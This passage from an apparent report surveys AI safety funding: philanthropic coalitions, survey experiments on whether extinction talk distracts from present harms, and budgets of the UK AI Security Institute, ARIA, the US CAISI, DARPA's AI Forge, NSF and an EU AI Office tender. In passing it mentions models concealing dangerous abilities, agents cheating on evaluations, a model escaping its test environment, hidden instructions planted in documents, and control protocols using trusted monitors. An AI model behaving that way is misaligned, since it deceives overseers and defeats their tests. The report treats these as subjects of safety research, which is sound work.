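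The European AI & Society Fund is more openly hostile to the companies. It writes on its website that "a few powerful corporations" have taken control of AI's direction to serve themselves. It also treats warnings of danger as a source of corporate power, noting that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply while the company warned about its own Mythos model.

Funders also point to harms that people can see now. The European fund mentions discrimination, chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves, and data centres that raise electricity bills. American members also cite public anxiety. In a June 2025 Pew survey quoted in the May announcement, half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. Other Pew research found that 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

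None of these reasons requires a funder to think catastrophe is unlikely. A funder could fear extinction and still believe that voters should control AI, or that a foundation experienced in labour rights should keep working on them. Palfrey told Fast Company that even MacArthur's entire $9 billion in assets would not come close to what the technology industry is investing. A funder with so much less money than the industry may prefer to fund advocates, who can sometimes change what much larger sums are spent on.

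### The charge of distraction

Some critics think talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is hurting today. In June 2023, shortly after leading scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk, an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on existing risks. That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention away from the existing ones.

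The argument has a plausible mechanism, since newspapers have limited space, legislatures have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what matters. Companies may also prefer a debate about future machines to one about their current products. But worries can reinforce one another, and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that they usually do. Someone alarmed by a chatbot's effect on a child may become more willing to believe that companies can't control stronger systems.

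*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

| Study | Date in 2024 | Participants |
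|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 1 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | May 21 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | June 13 | 4,800 in the United States |

Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. In the first study, participants then rated whether AI could cause several outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

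Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal ratings are strange if "existential" has its usual meaning, since human extinction should have a far greater impact than biased hiring. Participants may not have taken the scenarios literally.

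Headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

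In the second study, however, the existential headlines reduced the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third study found a small increase of 0.11, also not significant. It deserves more weight because it had more participants and asked them to rate every statement about each kind of outcome, while the second study used one chosen at random. Still, "no consistent evidence of distraction" describes the findings better than the paper's unqualified title does.

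The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines on people who knew they were taking a survey. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, especially if editors have to drop one story to run another. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes herself made the narrower claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

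Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion from the opposite concern. They wanted to mobilise the public, and argued from message testing that warning about extinction is a poor way to do it. Public concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, present harms are unlikely to lose public attention to extinction risk.

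### Why attention does not settle the question of money

A few people control most of the money in AI safety, and they are very different from the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiment. If one donor moved $50 million from civil rights groups to alignment research while every participant stayed just as concerned about bias, the experiment would show no distraction even though the civil rights groups had lost the money. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in citing the experiment as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

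Whether funding for catastrophic risks displaces work on present harms depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Much of Coefficient's AI money might have gone to malaria or farm animals, which its main donors also support, and very little to algorithmic bias. Jaan Tallinn probably would not have given his fortune to labour unions either. Displacement is more likely inside an institution with a fixed technology budget, such as a university, a government research agency or a general-purpose foundation. It could also happen if students who might have studied discrimination choose alignment fellowships because they pay better.

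Grant records are more relevant than surveys, and they show no collapse in funding for present harms. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings that AI could cause extinction, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the large AI companies, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, and Humanity AI pledged $500 million two years later.

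Attention to extinction risk may have displaced some funding for present harms even though that funding grew. ChatGPT's release made every kind of AI concern more prominent, and foundations might have given still more to present harms if extinction risk had received no attention. Critics could also be referring to present harms' share of AI funding rather than the amount. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. A group that competes with alignment laboratories for staff or legislators' time could find both harder to get even while its budget grows.

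### The complaint that large foundations neglect catastrophe

People worried about extinction have the opposite complaint. Ford has an endowment of $16 billion and MacArthur has one of $9 billion, but neither the coalition's first pooled round nor MacArthur's aligned grants include any money explicitly for preventing a global disaster. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, states the principle behind this complaint, that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

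If a foundation's trustees put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at only one in a thousand, the expected toll is eight million deaths, since about eight billion people are alive. Trustees could think such a risk deserves some of their money without finding extinction probable or caring about distant generations. On this view, uncertainty about a disaster is a reason to investigate it, so calling the danger "speculative" does not rebut the case for funding.

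The foundations have two reasonable replies. First, there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate the one-in-a-thousand figure, and the same arithmetic could justify spending on any imagined disaster that is bad enough. A foundation can check whether a lawsuit stopped an employer from using a biased system. Second, an additional dollar may do more where less has been spent. An extra $10 million would add about 1% to Coefficient's expected AI commitments this year but would more than double Humanity AI's first pooled round.

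The second reply is less convincing than it looks from the numbers alone, because large foundations could contribute more than money. Ford or MacArthur could supply some of the independent judgement that Coefficient's critics want. They would also bring in people whom the existing funders seldom reach, through their long relationships with unions, civil rights groups and universities.

Some of the policy work that Humanity AI already supports might also help. If a law gave independent auditors access to AI models, they could identify a hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants or a model that conceals dangerous abilities. But these tests are very different, and auditors trained and paid to check hiring tools might not know how to detect concealed abilities.

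## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and research agencies

Britain's AI Security Institute mainly tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ministers set it up within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It employs scientists and gives grants to outside researchers. Its role is advisory, and the leading companies give it access to their models by agreement, often before release. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by spring 2026, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

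The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons for a public laboratory. Companies' own safety research follows no common standard, and only governments can run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a charity would probably need to employ people who know how to make a nerve agent to check whether a model gives accurate help with one.

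### Budget

The institute had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, and DSIT planned £60 million for each of the next four years, or £240 million in total. That would have been a 9% cut before inflation. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say what period it would cover. The new money would raise the budget to £90 million a year if spread over the same four years, or to £100 million a year if spread over the last three.

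Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the extra £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the 2025/26 budget was about $89 million, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

The budget understates the AI Security Institute's resources because it leaves out much of the institute's computing. The institute's *About* page mentions priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure is the value of national facilities shared with many other researchers, so it can't be added to the institute's budget.

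### From Safety to Security

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would keep working on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It would also gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other DSIT programmes would handle.

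Loss of control stayed within the institute's remit. Kyle wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious users, and that the government must not ignore them. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, still named "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

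The name change may have shifted little funding. Kyle said in a ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The UK government's earlier guidance, *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, gives him some support, since it described the institute's focus until then as how people could misuse models and how models could cause inadvertent harm. Still, a researcher who wanted to test models for racial bias now had to look elsewhere for funding.

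Work on fraud and abuse images counts here as misuse safeguards, but it could equally count as near-term harm mitigation, since criminals already use AI for both. The institute therefore does more about present harms than its lack of work on bias might suggest.

The institute publishes its research areas but not the number of staff or the budget for each. Its website gives seven examples:

- cyber misuse and safeguards, which are about misuse;
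- alignment, control and autonomy, which are about AI systems that act against people's intentions;
- human influence, which is about how people could use AI to sway others' views;
- societal resilience.

A count of headings is a poor guide to spending, as one team could be ten times the size of another. According to DSIT, the institute's main publication of the year, the Frontier AI Trends Report, covered capabilities in areas such as cyber, chemistry and biology. This suggests that misuse makes up a large share of the in-house work, probably larger than its share of the grants.

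### The Alignment Project

The institute has run three grant programmes with different purposes. The Alignment Project is by far the largest.

| | Alignment Project | Challenge Fund | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 2025 | March 2025 | 2024 |
| Total | over £27 million | £5 million | about £4 million |
| Size of each grant | £50,000 to £1 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | up to £200,000 |
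| Number of projects | over 60 | at least 25 if fully spent | 20 |
| Main concern | AI systems that act against people's intentions | misuse, oversight and critical systems | failures in sectors that depend on AI |

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* page sets researchers two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. If a bank uses an AI agent to write software, research on the first problem might produce a way for a weaker but trusted model to check each change before it takes effect. Research on the second might produce a training method that makes the agent unlikely to plant a flaw.

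Both belong under superhuman-alignment research, because the fund is meant to prepare for systems more capable than today's. The fund draws on an unusually wide range of disciplines. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* mentions cognitive science, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. Complexity theory can help show when a person or a weak computer could reliably check the work of a much stronger system.

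The fund had just over £15 million at its launch. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud computing credits for researchers and possible venture capital for commercial ideas. By February 2026 the fund's total had passed £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, accounts for nearly half of the increase. Microsoft also joined, but the announcements do not give the size of its contribution.

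The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page lists three kinds of outside backer: Canadian and Australian public bodies; the companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic; and philanthropic and private funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most British public research money, is also a member.

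Outside experts review the proposals, and an advisory board that includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser guides the project. OpenAI wrote that its grant would not influence the selection and would only let the fund support more of the projects that had already passed review. But the fund is not fully separate from the companies, since the advisory board named at the launch included a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, whom Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies as a member of OpenAI's board. Experts with such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. The institute's reliance on the same companies for access to the models it tests may be a bigger worry.

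Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, raised a different objection in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). He said that safety also depends on who owns the infrastructure, and warned against relying too much on foreign technology companies. Civo competes with some of those companies, so Boost has a commercial interest in the argument.

The first round supported projects in eight countries. In February 2026 Capacity reported that a second round would follow later in the year, and in March the institute still expected to reopen applications that summer. By August it was telling researchers it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

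The institute gives no reason for the change on its website. One possible reason is that Geoffrey Irving and others left the alignment team to found Resolution. The Alignment Project had promised grantees help from that team, including an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is also more than four times the Alignment Project's total of about $36 million.

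When the project began, its budget looked large beside private funding. Transformer, a news publication whose main funder is Coefficient, counted about $12 million in technical alignment and oversight grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, less than the project's £15 million. Coefficient's figure for technical research that year is $46 million, so Transformer probably used a narrower definition.

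### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund is a general programme for AI security research. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* emphasises misuse and the protection of critical systems, but also calls for ways to monitor AI systems that act on their own. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience.

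Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a two-stage selection in which applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and those who passed worked with an institute researcher on a full proposal. The institute gave priority to research that would not happen without its money. This is a sensible test for a small fund, although applicants have an incentive to claim that nobody else would pay.

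The payment terms favour established institutions. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, and considers an advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a new nonprofit with three employees may not be able to.

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The institute's systemic grants, the first it delivered, support research on the hospitals, banks, power grids and other systems in which people use AI. A model might pass every laboratory test and still cause a crisis if all the hospitals in a region depended on it and it stopped working.

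Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, helped run the programme. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* notice offered £200,000 for 12 months and promised larger awards in later rounds. The institute chose 20 projects. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) puts the total at about £4 million, which is what 20 grants of the maximum size would cost, so the true total may be a little lower.

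### How the grants divide

The three programmes total £36 million. All of the Alignment Project's funding counts as superhuman-alignment research, and all of the systemic grants count as resilience. The Challenge Fund has four stated areas, so a quarter of its funding is counted towards each. The safeguards quarter counts as misuse safeguards, the control and alignment quarters as superhuman-alignment research, and the societal resilience quarter as resilience.

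The public share of the Alignment Project is harder to establish because the funders have not published a full list of contributions. OpenAI's contribution is known, so it can be subtracted. The last column of the table shows a more cautious case in which British public bodies supplied only £10 million. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

| Category | All money | Without OpenAI's grant | If Britain supplied £10 million |
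|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman-alignment research | 29.5 (82%) | 23.9 (79%) | 12.5 (66%) |
| Misuse safeguards | 1.25 (3%) | 1.25 (4%) | 1.25 (7%) |
| Resilience | 5.25 (15%) | 5.25 (17%) | 5.25 (28%) |
| Near-term harm mitigation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36.0 | 30.4 | 19.0 |

Alignment research would receive less than half of the public money only if British public bodies had put less than £4 million into the Alignment Project. That seems unlikely, as three of them are members. If the Challenge Fund's entire £5 million were counted as misuse safeguards, alignment would still receive 75% of the full £36 million, with 14% for misuse safeguards and 11% for resilience.

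These percentages describe only the grants, not the institute as a whole. The £36 million covers several years, while the institute's own budget was £66 million in one year. Ministers may also have good reason to keep misuse research in-house, since it often involves secret information or dangerous materials, while a mathematician can work on alignment at any university.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

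The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky, long-term research on behalf of the British government. Its Safeguarded AI programme, announced in 2024, has £59 million, according to Transformer. That is more than twice the total for the Alignment Project, to which ARIA also contributes.

Safeguarded AI seeks mathematical assurance that an AI system will behave safely in a particular job. In the original design, researchers build a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the system will act and write a precise specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A separate program then checks a proof that the AI system's proposed action will keep within the specification, or will break it only with a very small probability, and blocks actions that lack such a proof.

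In an electricity grid, for example, the model would describe power stations, lines and demand, and the specification might forbid overloading any line. An AI system could then propose a new way to balance the grid. The engineers could rely on the proof without understanding how the system found the plan or trusting its motives. The method is attractive for systems more capable than people because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one.

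The method's weak point is its model of the world, because a proof about the grid is no help if the model omits a faulty transformer or a possible attack on the control room. Writing a complete specification is harder still for open-ended work, such as running a company, because nobody can list every unacceptable outcome in advance. The method therefore suits machinery and infrastructure better than a general-purpose assistant.

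Counting Safeguarded AI as superhuman-alignment research would raise that category's share to about 93% of a combined £95 million. Some of the programme could also count as resilience, because safer control of a grid helps society whether or not the AI is superhuman.

ARIA's budget will rise from £220 million a year to £400 million by 2029/30, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. The increase will not necessarily mean more money for AI safety. The announcement's example of ARIA's work is robots that might help with adult social care.

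### Resilience in the October 2026 budget

The October 2026 package has a very different balance from the institute's grants.

| Item | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | several |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | resilience |
| National centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million | resilience |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | resilience |
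| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | resilience |

Resilience accounts for £295 million of this £415 million, or 71%. The biosecurity lab will use AI to detect biological threats, and the cyber programmes will use it to find weaknesses and improve defences. The Treasury also announced £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare. This funding goes toward mitigating near-term harms, but it is small compared with the rest.

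OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity lab credits for using their models, with a face value of up to £200 million, twice the government's cash contribution to the lab. The total excludes these credits and OpenAI's cyberdefence offer because both are in-kind support.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a larger budget figure of £500 million. The money covers tests of frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Treasury's list overlaps with this one but includes biosecurity, which the prime minister's summary does not mention. The two figures can't be added together, and departments have yet to spend either allocation.

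### Official views of severity

Ministers have become much more alarmed since the institute changed its name. In February 2025 Kyle asked Parliament only to "consider the possibility" of risks from AI models themselves. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, described the country as crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Narayan also covered less extreme risks, beginning the speech's account of the government's duties with new social harms, such as AI-made intimate images, and acknowledging public anxiety about jobs.

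Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the strongest warning on November 30, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this could lead to systems that improve themselves without human involvement. He called this a "dangerous tipping point" and wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 that people must always keep control of AI.

Burnham's evidence was a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls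 for global action*, 2026).

That is a serious warning from a body that tests the models, but the quoted passages give neither the probability nor the size of the harm. The directors wrote of "potentially significant consequences for harm", which could mean anything from a bad cyberattack to permanent loss of control. Burnham added that he did not want to create a sense that "all is doom".

The government is more specific about mid-scale harm. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), organisations reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may reflect greater awareness, since victims are more likely to report AI involvement when it is widely discussed. But an attack that Burnham believed AI had assisted had just taken services at the work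 and pensions ministry offline. The centre has also told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

DSIT's list of principal risks is more conventional. It contained ten risks at the end of March 2026, including cyberattacks on public services, outages lasting days or weeks, and the unplanned closure of a research university. DSIT rated both the cyber risk and the outage risk as "very likely" and high impact. Loss of control of AI was not on the list. The omission is weak evidence about the government's beliefs, because the list covers threats to the department's own objectives and was at least eight months old when the institute wrote to Burnham. Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, on the day he made that letter public.

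## Public funding in the United States, the European Union and Canada

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, has about a ninth of the British institute's budget. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30.

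The centre has had three names. Under President Biden it was the AI Safety Institute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become CAISI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most budget documents still call it CAISI.

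In American government documents, "super intelligence" now means any AI, including a chatbot that drafts letters. Anyone sorting grants can therefore no longer treat the term in a title as a sign of research on systems more capable than people.

### What the 2025 change moved towards

The 2025 change made CAISI a service to industry and a means of competing with other countries. NIST (2025) described it as companies' main government contact for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it".

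The current task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page closely follows the 2025 list. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for threats to national security. It also checks foreign models for hidden backdoors and signs of foreign influence. Abroad, it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help the United States dominate international standards.

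CAISI's tests are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are misuse risks, and the harm they cause could range from a local poisoning to a global pandemic. The list does not include loss of control, discrimination or job loss. "Such as" allows for other risks, but "demonstrable" favours those that a laboratory can show today, like a model's ability to find a software flaw, over those that are harder to demonstrate, like the chance that a future model will seize power.

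Some of the recent work goes a little beyond the three named risks. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. Another document covers preparing for incidents during model training and testing, which could include a model escaping its test environment. CAISI has also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which can make tests for any kind of danger unreliable.

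The White House is taking closer control of CAISI. In October it planned to place three senior CAISI officials under its science office director and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, so the move could give its findings more weight. It could also make CAISI's staff less independent if a finding embarrasses the White House.

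### CAISI's budget

Proposed annual funding for CAISI ranges from $15 million to $100 million, but none of the proposals had become law as of the latest documents.

| Figure for CAISI | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | up to $10 million | approved by Congress |
| Fiscal year 2027, president's request | $27 million | request |
| Fiscal year 2027, House committee | up to $15 million | recommendation |
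| Obernolte's CAISI bill | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | authorisation in a pending bill |
| Trahan–Obernolte draft | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | authorisation in a discussion draft |

An authorisation allows Congress to provide money later but provides none itself. Roll Call reports that Representative Jay Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. His separate draft with Representative Lori Trahan includes $100 million, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site. On November 12, six weeks into the 2027 fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its spending bill.

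Congress's funding instruction for 2026 protected CAISI less than the rest of NIST's AI work. It directed "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore have cut CAISI's funding without breaking the instruction, but could not have given it more than $10 million of that money.

Agencies also don't always use their money in the year they get it. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $51.0 million for AI in 2025, of which NIST obligated, or legally committed, $38.2 million. It expected to obligate $70.0 million in 2026, more than that year's $56.0 million in funding, presumably by using what remained from 2025. Comparing obligations would therefore suggest that AI work nearly doubled in 2026, although Congress raised its funding by only 10%.

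The president's 2027 budget request would add $16 million to what NIST describes as an existing base of $11 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Judging by its stated purpose, most of this testing counts as misuse safeguards. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". This money could pay for evaluations of a model's political slant, which would fall outside the four categories, but it could also pay for published tests of weapons knowledge.

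NIST budgets $829,000, about 5% of the increase, for grants to outside researchers, and more for research contracts and equipment. The increase would create 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, with no post titled biologist or chemist. The highest listed salary is $169,279, while Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs Jaan Tallinn's grant rounds, advertises engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, according to Manifund. So CAISI may have trouble filling the posts even if Congress pays for them.

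NIST promises to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. By 2029 the figures would be 12 and five. These targets show that NIST considers its present budget enough for only about one report a quarter. The number of reports is a poor measure of a testing laboratory, though, because one report that uncovers a dangerous ability is worth more than several that find nothing new.

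The request would cut NIST's budget by more than half, and CAISI is the only programme that would get an increase. Most of the fall comes from dropping one-time projects that Congress had added, but the request would also cut biotechnology and biomanufacturing by $20.4 million, or 35%, and cybersecurity and privacy by $4.5 million, or 5%. Much of the biotechnology money helps manufacturers, so that work is not equivalent to CAISI's testing. Still, NIST would gain staff to test whether AI helps people make biological weapons while losing money for the biotechnology measurement science it would need to understand such threats.

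The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended $15 million for CAISI, which has to cover a new grant programme on AI chip security and on location verification, which helps enforce export controls. This is governance spending, like the hardware guarantees that Tallinn has funded. The committee did not specify how much the programme should receive, so the amount left for testing models could be well below $15 million. It also recommended up to $6 million for standards for screening synthetic DNA orders, four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for SecureDNA in 2025. This screening is purely a safeguard against misuse, and its funding would not appear in a search for AI safety spending.

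### AI Forge

The main new American research programme is AI Forge. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science outside medicine. CAISI collaborates closely on it. The idea comes from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the website of the programme's forum, adds a fourth subject, assurance.

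A goal of AI Forge is to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to predict failures early enough to act and to identify their causes afterwards. For example, if an AI system that sorts satellite images started to mistake farm vehicles for rocket launchers, researchers might find an internal signal that appears before the error and use it as an alarm. They might then trace the signal to the training images that caused the error.

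The control work is about how people can keep authority over AI agents when a mission's objectives change and the agents become more capable. For example, if a commander cancels a supply run halfway through, the agent directing the lorries has to stop, even after hours of pursuing the original goal. The control work is the part of AI Forge closest to research on aligning superhuman AI, because it explicitly allows for agents becoming more capable.

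Adversarial robustness means that a system works properly even when someone is trying to make it fail. An enemy could paint a pattern on a tank so that a model does not recognise it, or hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. Assurance usually means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its job, as an aircraft maker must do before its planes can carry passengers.

Universities lead the research, but companies and government agencies help to choose and manage it through the forum. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university first expresses interest in joining, and Riverside Research, a nonprofit, sends members the calls for proposals and handles their submissions. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* also describes a planned event where teams would pitch their ideas. Each university had to send a single response approved by a senior official, which suits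 institutions with large research offices better than small teams of early-career researchers.

DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information but gives no total budget or award sizes. Granted AI, a grant-search service, gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million per project, which DARPA's page does not confirm. If that range is right, an amount equal to CAISI's entire 2026 allowance would pay for three to 13 projects. The forum's undated page shows 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results, so AI Forge may have awarded little or nothing when that page went up.

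DARPA (2026) describes the programme as a complement to commercial work, intended to take on early research that companies have not funded and reduce the risk enough that they will. That is a sensible use of public money if companies neglect such research because their rivals would share the benefits, but less so if they would have done it anyway. AI Forge also offers companies a say in how the government verifies future systems. They know the technology best, but they have an interest in tests that their own models can pass.

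Nobody can reliably divide AI Forge among the four categories without project descriptions or a budget. It uses alignment researchers' methods, and an alignment laboratory could use nearly any of its results. But its stated aim is reliable and secure AI for national security, which includes image classifiers far less capable than a person. Counting all of AI Forge as superhuman-alignment research would overstate how much the American government spends on that problem.

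### The National Science Foundation's earlier grants

NSF funded AI safety research before AI Forge, with less emphasis on defence. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a joint programme with Open Philanthropy worth up to $20 million. The first round of awards totalled $10.9 million. Applicants had to address the safety of a whole system, such as a robot or a vehicle, in which one part had learned its behaviour from data. They also had to consider unusual conditions that the training data might not include.

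The call had two application deadlines, the second in January 2024. Like AI Forge, the programme is hard to classify because a proof that a delivery robot will not hit a pedestrian may or may not extend to a system that outperforms its designers. It also combined public and private money, so a researcher might have received a federal grant partly paid for by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Anyone adding up both funders' totals could count that grant twice.

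NSF's wider budget matters more for research on present harms. The president asked Congress to cut the agency by nearly 55% in 2027 and to eliminate its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). COSSA, which represents social scientists, is campaigning to save the directorate. The House bill would cut NSF by 20%, to $7.0 billion, and neither eliminates nor protects the directorate. Economists who study job loss and psychologists who study children's use of chatbots could lose a source of funding, even though no one has decided that those harms are unimportant.

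### The European Union's tender

European law names a wider range of harms than CAISI's task list. The AI Act of 2024 imposes special duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The act's introductory text lists examples including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias. Other parts of the act cover AI in hiring, credit and education, where the harm typically falls on an individual applicant who is rejected.

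The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, needs technical help to tell whether companies are meeting their duties. In July 2025 it invited bids for contracts in six lots, worth €9.08 million in total. Five lots each cover one type of risk, and the sixth is for software the office can use to test AI agents.

| Lot | Category |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | misuse safeguards |
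| Loss of control | superhuman-alignment research |
| Cyber offence | misuse safeguards |
| Harmful manipulation | misuse safeguards |
| Sociotechnical risks | near-term harm mitigation |
| Interface for evaluating agents | governance |

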